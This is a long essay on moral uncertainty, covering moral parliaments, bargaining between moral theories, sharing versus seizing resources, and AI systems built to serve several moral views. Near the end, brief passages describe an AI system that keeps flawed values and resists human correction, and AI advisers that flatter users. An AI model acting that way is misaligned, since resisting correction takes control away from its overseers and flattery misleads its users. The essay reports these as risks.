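In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 per cent credence (degree of belief) in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a rule against ever eating pork.

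If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, even though she thinks ordering it is 60 per cent likely to be wrong. This approach also depends on how people divide up theories. Someone 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism and 10 per cent sure of egoism would have to follow egoism if she split utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions. If Kira instead picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. But that ignores how bad the other dishes are under each theory.

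A more popular approach is to maximise expected moral value. For each dish, Kira would multiply its value on each theory by her credence in that theory, then add up the results. She would probably order the curry, which avoids serious wrongdoing on every theory. However, she needs a common scale to compare a broken rule with a loss of happiness, and there is no agreed way to construct one. Maximising expected value can also be fanatical, meaning that a theory with enormous stakes determines the choice even if it is almost certainly false. If Kira gave a tiny credence to the claim that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, avoiding insect deaths might dominate her life.

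Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Kira imagines a parliament of 100 delegates, in which her four theories hold 40, 30, 10 and 20 seats. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide. They don't need a common scale for comparing their theories, and a theory gets no extra seats for having more at stake. But its delegates can concede on matters they care little about in return for support on matters they care about more.

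### Voting as if by lottery

Under majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

Suppose 90 delegates value option A at 100 and option B at 0, while the other ten value A at 0 and B at 100. A compromise, C, is worth 95 to the 90 delegates and 60 to the ten. If each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote and everyone votes for their favourite, the larger group can expect 90 and the smaller group 10. Both groups do better if everyone votes for C. Under majority voting, the 90 delegates would choose A.

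A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everyone opposed. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, and then having Kira choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice that no lottery was held, but Kira's delegates are imaginary, so she can stipulate that they never find out.

The parliament can still be inconsistent. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so Kira's choices between pairs of options conflict with one another. She could avoid this by holding a single vote on all the decisions of her life, but nobody could work out the result.

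### Bargaining with credences as weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and adapt the Nash solution. With credence *p* in the first of two theories, they choose the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)ᵖ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)¹⁻ᵖ,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the option's values on the two theories and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the values of the disagreement point. This is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains, weighted by credence. Since logarithms rise steeply at first and then flatten, the formula favours options that give every theory a reasonable gain. Dividing one theory into several identical versions makes no difference, because their exponents add up.

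Imaginary delegates have no real fallback if talks fail, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds:

- the worst available result for each theory;
- a lottery in which each theory decides everything with a probability equal to its credence;
- a fixed alternative, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice of disagreement point partly determines whether the method avoids fanaticism. Suppose Kira is 99 per cent sure of one theory, and a rival theory favours a different option, with each theory preferring its favourite by 1 point. If the likely theory places the disagreement point 200 points below the option it considers worse, while the unlikely theory places it only half a point below the option it considers worse, the formula selects the unlikely theory's favourite. The likely theory's delegates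 give way because they would lose so much if bargaining broke down.

The method can also give different answers depending on whether someone considers their choices separately or together. Jenny is equally unsure between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours the work on extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless but strongly opposes killing. If Jenny considers the choices separately, under the formula she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 on both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers them together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which is worth 9 on both. Real groups can gain in the same way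 by negotiating over several issues at once.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected value. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which approach is better.

### Dividing resources by credence

The two methods differ clearly over donations. Suppose Jane is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills for children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens. Her other theory reverses the ratio. If she spends *d* per cent of her money on deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8*d*, so she would maximize it by giving everything to deworming. Under the weighted Nash formula, with the worst results as the disagreement point, she would split her money 60 to 40.

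Many people find the split attractive, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to deworming satisfies the Nash formula equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with a lottery.

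Kaczmarek and colleagues start by splitting Jane's money among imagined representatives of each theory, giving each a share equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal that benefits them all, so the disagreement point is proportional division. If several deals would benefit everyone, the unweighted Nash solution selects one. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* set out an earlier version of this approach.

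Trade matters when the theories would otherwise work against each other. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people seriously harms them. The utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment, the anti-natalist would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both also value bed nets against malaria, though only three-tenths as much as their own favourite cause. They therefore agree to spend everything on bed nets, much as Rebecca and Christopher sent their money to Oxfam.

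Some choices have no middle option. In one case, Jane can push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and she has 10 per cent credence in a theory that says she should. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a chance of deciding equal to Jane's credence in the theory it represents, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which Jane does whatever the lottery is most likely to select, so she doesn't push him.

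The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets people try out such methods. Users choose how many delegates represent each worldview, how much each worldview values various kinds of benefit, and how well different projects provide those benefits. The tool then allocates a budget by voting, Nash bargaining, proportional division or expected value. It is meant both for individuals who are unsure and for groups whose members disagree, although these are different problems.

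### One allocation under several rules

Suppose someone has 90 per cent credence in a satiable theory and 10 per cent in a resource-hungry one, and must divide 1,000 identical galaxies between the two theories. On the satiable theory, *r* galaxies are worth *r*/(*r* + 1), while on the resource-hungry theory they are worth *r*. On each theory, galaxies used for the other are worth nothing. The table shows how many galaxies the satiable theory gets, and how much of the maximum possible value is then achieved on each theory.

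| Method | Galaxies for the satiable theory | Value on the satiable theory | Value on the resource-hungry theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal stakes | 94 | 99.0% | 90.6% |
| Expected value, resource-hungry stakes 1,000 times higher | 2 | 67% | 99.8% |
| Proportional division | 900 | 99.99% | 10% |
| Weighted Nash, worst results as disagreement point | 90 | 99.0% | 91% |
| Weighted Nash, lottery as disagreement point | 246 | 99.7% | 75% |

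"Equal stakes" means that having all the galaxies is worth 1 on each theory and having none is worth 0. In the fourth row, the best number of galaxies for the satiable theory, *x*, satisfies *x*² + 10*x* = 9,000, so *x* is 90.

Maximizing expected value with equal stakes gives almost the same answer as weighted bargaining from the worst results. This fits Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's observation that bargaining resembles expected value when each theory's values are put on a standard scale. But if the stakes are 10,000 times higher on the resource-hungry theory, maximizing expected value gives the satiable theory nothing. The bargaining results stay the same because the Nash solution does not depend on the units used to measure each theory's values.

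Proportional division gives the satiable theory ten times as many galaxies as it needs to reach 99 per cent of its maximum. Bargaining cannot correct this, because the other representative can offer only identical galaxies in return.

That changes if the galaxies differ. In the earlier example of one near galaxy and 1,000 far ones, the resource-hungry theory's representative would trade its tenth of the near galaxy for the other 900 far ones under the Nash solution. This would give the theory 99.9 per cent of its maximum, though it has 10 per cent of the credence.

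### From one person's theories to rival groups

The disagreement points in the table correspond to different situations between real groups. Proportional division is like secure property, where a resource-hungry minority owns a tenth of the galaxies. The lottery is like a fight that destroys nothing, in which the minority has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Using the worst results is like a breakdown that leaves both sides with nothing. A small minority could rarely cause such a breakdown, so the 91 per cent from that disagreement point is a poor guide to what it would get. If the galaxies are identical and property is secure, the minority gets 10 per cent.

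The advantage of satiable views carries over more reliably to real groups. If the satiable theory has only 1 per cent of the credence, proportional division still gives it ten galaxies and 91 per cent of its maximum. A real group with the same preferences and 1 per cent of the resources would do equally well.

However, credence differs from power. If a group doubles its army, it may get a larger share of a bargain, but nobody has more reason to think its moral view is true. When Kira hears a convincing argument against one of her theories, that theory loses delegates at once, whereas a group that loses an argument still controls its galaxies. Rethink Priorities' tool can represent either situation, since its setup guide lets the number of delegates reflect how much weight different stakeholders should have. If a user enters shares of influence, the result isn't a guide to what is right.

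Kira can also remove most of the problems real negotiators face. Under proportional-chances voting, ten of her delegates could threaten to vote for something the other 90 regard as a disaster, but she can forbid such threats, and nobody suffers if she ignores them. She can also stipulate that the delegates tell the truth about what they value, whereas real parties may exaggerate to get better terms. And because she alone acts on the result, no delegate can break a promise. Models like hers therefore show what compromise could achieve among honest parties who make no threats and keep their word.

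### Satisfying preferences or pooling judgements

As Forethought notes, combining people's best guesses about what is right can lead to a very different outcome from giving them what they want. Pooling judgements can find the correct view even when nobody favours it.

Suppose two people each start with 10 per cent credence in a view V and 90 per cent in a rival. They then reflect separately, and each finds a different consideration that is four times as likely to turn up if V is true than if the rival is. Each person's credence in V rises to about 31 per cent, so both still favour the rival. A bargain that served only their favourite views would give V nothing. But if they share their findings, and the two considerations are independent, both should raise their credence in V to 64 per cent.

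Averaging their credences would miss this, because the average would stay at 31 per cent. Still, if they then divided their resources in proportion to credence, V would get 31 per cent instead of nothing. Unlike trade, pooling does not need a minority that already holds the correct view. It needs only people who give that view some credence and are willing to act on the combined result. Someone who just wants more shrines to himself has no moral judgement to pool, because his wish is only a preference.

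Pooling credences need not reduce the minority's influence. Suppose a society averages people's credences, weighted by their power, and divides resources among moral views in proportion to those averages. If the minority is certain of the correct view, that view receives a share of resources at least equal to the minority's share of power, and more if other people partly believe it. But if the society gives everything to the view with the highest average credence, a small minority may end up with nothing, as it can when a majority bans what the minority values.

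People would also have a reason to lie. If stated credences determine how a society uses its resources, someone who is 60 per cent sure of a view can direct more towards it by claiming to be certain. Even honest people may share a mistake, and pooling their credences would then make them more confident without making them more likely to be right.

These problems are worth trying to solve if moral realism is true, because everyone is then trying to answer the same question and one person's reflection can be evidence for another. Subjectivists have less reason to pool moral judgements. Other people's reflection may help a subjectivist correct factual mistakes or notice an inconsistency, but it is evidence of what she would value only to the extent that her values are similar to theirs. If two subjectivists would still disagree after ideal reflection, averaging their views would not bring them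 closer to a shared truth, so they would do better to bargain.

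## What to do if you think your values are correct but may be wrong

Every group that bargains over the future thinks it is the minority with the correct values. Environmentalists, hedonists and the followers of each religion can all give reasons for their views, but if moral realism is true, most of them are wrong. Subjectivists may also be mistaken about their own considered values. Advising everyone to help the people with the correct values win is therefore a poor strategy, because each group would help itself.

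### Seizing or sharing

Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views, A and B, and can either seize all resources for A or share them with B's supporters. Seizing them secures all achievable value if A is correct and none if B is, so the expected value is 50 per cent of the maximum. If trade lets both views reach 90 per cent of their maximum, sharing secures 90 per cent whichever is correct. But if both views are resource-hungry and incompatible, an equal division secures only 50 per cent, the same as seizing.

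| Credence in A | Seize everything for A | Share, with 90% for each view | Share, with 50% for each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

More generally, let *p* be the credence in A, and let *a* and *b* be the fractions of achievable value that sharing secures if A or B is correct. Sharing is better when *p* is below *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*). With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, the limit is 90 per cent. If B's supporters can get 90 per cent of what they want while A's supporters give up only a thousandth of what they want, the limit rises to 99.9 per cent. If the views are incompatible and each gets half, the limit falls to 50 per cent, so seizing everything is better for anyone who thinks A more likely than B. Doubt about one's values therefore supports sharing under much the same conditions that make trade work.

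These figures assume that an attempt to seize everything would succeed. If it succeeds with probability *w*, and B's supporters take everything otherwise, its expected value is *pw* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). When *w* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever *p* is, so a group that is certain of its values can expect no more from a fight than one that is unsure. Dividing the resources equally would secure the same 0.5 without the damage a fight would cause.

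Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. It argues that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better for the United States than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. This is true for most national interests, because they have diminishing returns. On a linear moral view, the two are equally good unless the race wastes something.

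A ruler could also seize everything and then divide it among moral views, perhaps with the help of an imaginary moral parliament. If the ruler did this well, it could be as good as sharing. Doubt is therefore a reason to give resources to other views, but not necessarily to give other people power. But a ruler may abandon the plan after winning. With equal credence in A and B, and a 30 per cent chance of keeping to a division worth 0.9, seizing has an expected value of 0.62. The ruler may never have heard of the correct view, while people who hold it would speak up for it if they had some power.

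### The argument for seeking power

The commentary *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that people who expect almost no convergence on the correct view should try to make their own views decide the future. If nobody else will pursue the correct values, the obvious plan is to become as powerful as possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill answer this argument in the Forethought essay by considering how widely reflection might produce agreement. Almost nobody might converge with anyone who started from different preferences, humans might converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, or many humans, aliens and AI systems might all converge. They think convergence among humans alone is less plausible than it sounds, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Something in the world itself, such as much stronger arguments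 for the correct view, would have to lead humans to agree, and it would probably lead other beings to the same view.

The calculation starts with a person who has one billionth of all power in a world without convergence. The future is on track to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be if this person had all the power. MacAskill explains that this fraction is larger than the person's share of power because they might influence a major decision or gain from moral trade. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply their power a hundredfold. The future would then be worth one millionth of the maximum, a gain of about one part in a million.

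Suppose that, in a world with broad convergence, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and the future is worth 10 per cent of the best if it survives. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would add one part in a million to expected value, and raising the value of a surviving future by one part in a million would add 0.8 parts in a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes their life to either aim can do better than this without seeking power.

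This comparison also depends on how likely convergence is. Suppose broad convergence has a 10 per cent chance, there is otherwise none, and each strategy works only in its own scenario. Ordinary work is then the better choice only if it adds more than nine parts in a million where people converge. This means raising humanity's chance of survival by about 0.009 percentage points, which is a great deal for one person. A hundredfold increase in power is also a lot to expect, so the calculation makes power-seeking look less attractive without ruling it out.

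MacAskill has a second reason for acting as if convergence will happen, which he calls much more debatable. He thinks that if people would not converge, his own considered values would probably be closer to common sense and less concerned with the scale of the cosmos, so less would be at stake for him. This reason doesn't apply to someone whose considered values would be concerned with cosmic scale either way.

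The calculation also fails for people who are already extremely powerful, as MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote. A ruler who went from 1 to 2 per cent of all power could add a percentage point of value, 10,000 times as much as the person in the example could. Powerful people can also do more ordinary good, and raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points would be worth just as much to this ruler. But the argument is least reassuring about very powerful people, whose ambitions matter most.

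Another argument for concentrating power comes from the model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors. Suppose five issues must all go right. If a different person decides each issue and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being right, all five go right about 3 per cent of the time. A single ruler who has a 40 per cent chance of being right on all five, and is otherwise wrong on all five, does far better. Forethought accepts that one decision-maker can be better for this reason, even if somewhat worse at each decision. But the advantage disappears if the ruler's errors are also independent, and most rulers are right about some things and wrong about others.

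Forethought gives several reasons not to conclude that you would be the best ruler. People tend to succeed more when they work on things that others also want. Forethought also thinks people should often act as if they did not know which group they would belong to, in which case they would rather enlarge the total than help one group take a larger share. And people who gain power may use it less nobly than they now intend. Still, these reasons do not show that all efforts to gain influence are wrong. Opponents of slavery and campaigners for women's suffrage and civil rights, for example, spent decades building theirs.

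### Rights and promises

Many people think some ways of getting a good result are wrong. A surgeon may correctly believe that an operation would save a patient's life but still have no right to operate if the patient refuses. A group that knew the best use of every galaxy might likewise have no right to impose it on everyone else, because people have a claim to take part in decisions that govern their lives, even if they would decide badly.

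Promises can create further duties. If a company persuades staff, investors and governments to support it by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI, it owes them what it promised even after it becomes powerful enough to break the promise. This duty does not depend on whether the company's moral views are correct or on how it would spend the money it kept.

These reasons matter most when expected value favours seizing power, because two resource-hungry views are incompatible and one side thinks its own is more likely to be right. Even then, anyone who gives some credence to rights has a reason not to seize power. A consequentialist may reply that no promise is worth the loss of a billion galaxies, but few people are certain of consequentialism. How much weight rights should get against such large stakes is unsettled, as are other comparisons between moral theories.

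### Being nice to other value systems

In *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik argues that people should make small sacrifices to significantly help other value systems or to avoid significantly harming them. They should stop if the other side proves uncooperative.

His example is a university fair where fans of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, each run a booth. A club that helps with the fair's publicity and refreshments brings 10 sign-ups to each club. If it works on its own booth instead, it brings 15 to itself and none to the other. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it counts a rival sign-up as minus one half. If both help with the fair, each gets 20 sign-ups and a score of 10. If both work on their own booths, each gets 15 sign-ups and a score of 7.5. If only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. This is a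 prisoner's dilemma, and a club that considered only this year's sign-ups would work on its own booth.

But rivals may deal with each other again. Tomasik points out that people repay favours, remember injuries and talk about who can be trusted, and that each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that benefits everyone. He also appeals to moral uncertainty. A person might have held their rivals' values if they had been born with different genes and raised differently, and they may still come to hold them. Other people's beliefs are therefore some evidence of what one would believe after ideal reflection. A section by Caspar Oesterheld adds an argument based on cooperation with distant minds that reason alike, though he thinks its implications for dealings between humans are unclear.

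Most of these reasons become weaker if one group can take control forever, because it would then have no future trades to protect and little need of a good reputation. Tomasik advises against cheating even in secret, because a single slip could ruin a reputation and because he thinks it best to be someone who really wants to help. That is sensible advice for a club or a charity, but it would not restrain a group that was sure it could seize permanent control in one move. Moral uncertainty, rights and promises would still give that group reasons not to.

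Being ready to compromise also makes a minority easier to exploit. Tomasik cites Barack Obama's attempts to work with Republicans, in which he thinks the Democrats repeatedly made concessions and got nothing back. He advises starting with a cooperative gesture and stopping if the other side does not return it. Stopping then may be too late if the first gesture was to give up a whole galaxy, so a minority would do better to make large concessions in small steps, taking each step only if the other side has returned the last. It would also need a policy of not giving in to threats, since rivals might otherwise take its generosity as a sign that threats would work.

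Tomasik's rule can still guide people who disagree about settling space. He suggests that those who mainly want to reduce suffering should accept other people's wish to settle space, provided those people do more to reduce the suffering settlement would cause. People who want to settle space should work on making settlement more humane instead of more likely.

### Acting alone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia because he thought they would do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that we should expect such mistakes whenever many people can each act on their own. Even if they all want only what is best, the one who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

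In one model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus an independent random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one makes this mistake. Similarly, if 100 groups could try to seize control and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to try, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

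Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people in this situation to be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or accept the decision of a vote or an existing institution while still disagreeing. In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when the estimated benefit at least equals the typical error. The principle also applies when any one person could block a good project, since the most pessimistic person will tend to decide the outcome.

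The principle can mislead a minority that has the correct values. The model assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so the typical opinion is a good guide. If most people are wrong in the same direction, a vote will confirm their mistake. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. He would probably have kept silent if he had deferred to others who had access to the documents. They concede that history may not support conformity, but suggest that successful rebels may be better remembered than failed ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, treats the historical record as a serious objection.

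Someone who acts alone may be wrong, so it matters whether other people can still correct the mistake. Ellsberg's critics could answer him in public, and people can respond freely to an unpopular book or a new charity. Seizing control takes away their ability to correct the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote when three parties could act and millions would feel the effects. If two of the three are in favour but nearly all the millions are against, it may be morally better to count everyone, though they leave the question open. It is hard to see how a group could claim legitimacy for a decision about all the galaxies after consulting only those strong enough to take them.

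### Cheap shares, and views that deserve none

Someone who doubts their own view can insure against error with very few resources if the alternatives are satiable. Suppose a planner has 90 per cent credence in a linear view and divides the other 10 per cent among a thousand satiable views, each of which could reach 99 per cent of its maximum with one galaxy. Giving everything to the linear view has an expected value of 0.9. Giving each satiable view one of the 20 billion galaxies uses a 20-millionth of the total and raises the expected value to about 0.999. MacAskill notes that the importance of this depends on how one compares stakes across views. In this example, the planner should still set the thousand galaxies aside unless the stakes are over two million times higher on the linear view.

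Some satiable views need more than a galaxy. A view that forbids suffering anywhere needs laws that apply everywhere, which may require much larger concessions from the other groups.

Other views would take few resources to satisfy but should still get none. If the planner gave a tiny credence to the view that sinners should suffer forever, a single galaxy of prisons might satisfy it, but the harm to the prisoners would be enormous on every other view. People who hold such a view may be honest, keep their promises and threaten nobody, so Tomasik's rule about uncooperative groups does not exclude them. The objection to the bargain is that the prisoners have rights and did not agree to it.

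This exception is easy to abuse, because any group can claim that its rivals' practices offend its conscience and refuse to share anything. A fairer test is whether the group would accept the same rule of exclusion without knowing whether its own practices would be excluded. A ban on torture probably passes this test, but a ban on worshipping the wrong god does not. The test will not settle every case, because people disagree about which beings have rights, but it at least makes a group consider how its reasons would sound to its rivals. A group might also offer its rivals a harmless part of what they want, such as a galaxy where they can live by their own rules but hold no prisoners.

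### Agreeing before people know what they want

Nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection with superintelligent advisers. MacAskill suggests that people might therefore be more willing to agree to a widely accepted process of reflection now than after seeing its results.

For example, suppose ten equal groups expect that, after reflection, one of them will treasure a practice that the other nine mildly dislike, but they don't know which one. A ban would take away 90 per cent of what that group wants, while permission would take 1 per cent from each of the others. If the groups vote before reflecting, each expects to lose 9 per cent from a ban and 0.9 per cent from permission, so all ten would vote for permission. If they vote afterward, nine of the ten would vote for a ban.

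The agreement works only if it still binds people once they know their interests. It also requires people to believe that their values might change, because a believer who is certain of keeping her faith has no reason to insure against losing it. Forethought suspects that most people today would expect their views to survive reflection, or would find their more reflective selves alien and unappealing.

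Early agreements may also lock in early mistakes. If people divide the galaxies before anyone understands digital minds, they may give those minds no rights, and the beneficiaries will resist later changes. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The first agreements behind Intelsat, an international satellite network, were temporary, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought adds that a time limit could be measured in computation instead of calendar time, since AI systems might do centuries of thinking in a few years.

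Temporary agreements weaken the security that made early agreement attractive. If a minority's protection expires in 20 years, a majority that has grown stronger can decline to renew it. One solution is to make a few basic protections permanent, such as the right to take part in the next negotiation, and let the division of resources expire. This would not work for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as sending out the first probes at nearly the speed of light. Forethought therefore favours delaying these decisions, and suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system.

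### Keeping options open

Such delays might protect the kind of society that MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) calls a viatopia. This is an intermediate stage from which society is well placed to achieve a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who has not chosen a career. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look terrible to later generations, but he thinks the piecemeal approach gives too little guidance when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once.

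MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things people want whatever their other goals. The equivalents for a society might include wealth, knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society find a good direction, such as encouraging people to reflect on their values and designing debates so that better arguments win. *Why Viatopia Is Important* quotes an earlier description of viatopia as a state of society in which many moral points of view can flourish.

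Being on track for a near-best future is an uncontroversial goal, but it is hard to say which conditions would put a society there. MacAskill calls his list provisional, and some of its items conflict. A society must be stable enough to protect its debates but flexible enough to act on what it learns. Keeping every option open leaves terrible options open, and enforcing a delay could itself concentrate power. Even after a long and careful debate, views might not converge and there might be little room for trade. The proposal is most useful to people who expect reflection or bargaining to achieve something given time.

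### AI that serves several moral views

People may soon depend on AI systems for moral advice and help in negotiations, so the values of those systems could determine which views survive. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that current methods obscure real moral differences because they mostly train AI models on people's average preferences. Researchers in pluralistic alignment look for ways to preserve these differences. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims in 2024. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user chooses, or give each answer as often as a population would.

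An AI model whose answers matched the spread of public opinion would express a view held by one person in a million in about one answer in a million. A model that could take on any perspective would help a minority more, because it would give even a tiny group a capable negotiator, though it would do the same for a group that wanted something cruel.

Developers could also build moral doubt into the systems. *Accounting for Context* (2026) represents the values of different groups as credences in ethical theories and considers how context should shape them. Its example is a robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country, where one room holds insulin that is extremely hard to replace. As in a moral parliament, a credence could represent either how likely a theory is to be correct or how much support it has.

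Forethought would prefer AI systems that are morally uncertain and want to do what is best, whatever that is. A system with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But Forethought does not expect companies to build such systems, because companies want predictable answers that avoid controversy. A system that revised its own moral views might also resist human correction, which would be dangerous if its reasoning went wrong.

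### Persuasion instead of bargaining

If there is a moral truth, a minority may achieve more by argument than by trade. Suppose it has 1 per cent of power, and the other groups hold incompatible, resource-hungry views. Bargaining leaves it with about 1 per cent of achievable value. If it persuades people who hold a tenth of the remaining power, its share rises to 10.9 per cent. Open argument is also safer for people who may be wrong, because a group that listens may find out that it is mistaken. Forethought recommends gaining influence in ways that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public.

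Persuasion has this advantage only if good arguments persuade people more often than bad ones do. A group with the most persuasive AI system could win converts to any view. People who agree with a correct argument may still not act on it, and some arguments may be too unfamiliar to persuade people quickly. Forethought compares making such arguments to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. For subjectivists, persuading someone may just mean changing what that person values, which gives neither side any evidence that it was right.

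AI advisers could make honest argument easier or harder. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an AI system should not simply agree with a user who makes a contested moral claim. It should be able to hold a different view under pressure, and when it changes its answer, users should be able to tell whether it changed it for a reason or just to please them. Advisers that flatter everyone would make each group more confident that it is the minority with the correct values.

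A minority can both argue and trade, but the order matters. If groups permanently divide the galaxies before they have talked, an owner who later changes their mind can redirect only their own share, and owners who have left for distant galaxies may never hear the argument. If the groups talk for too long without an agreement, the strongest may take everything. A temporary agreement that protects each group while the argument continues would reduce both dangers, as long as the strongest group had reason to keep it.
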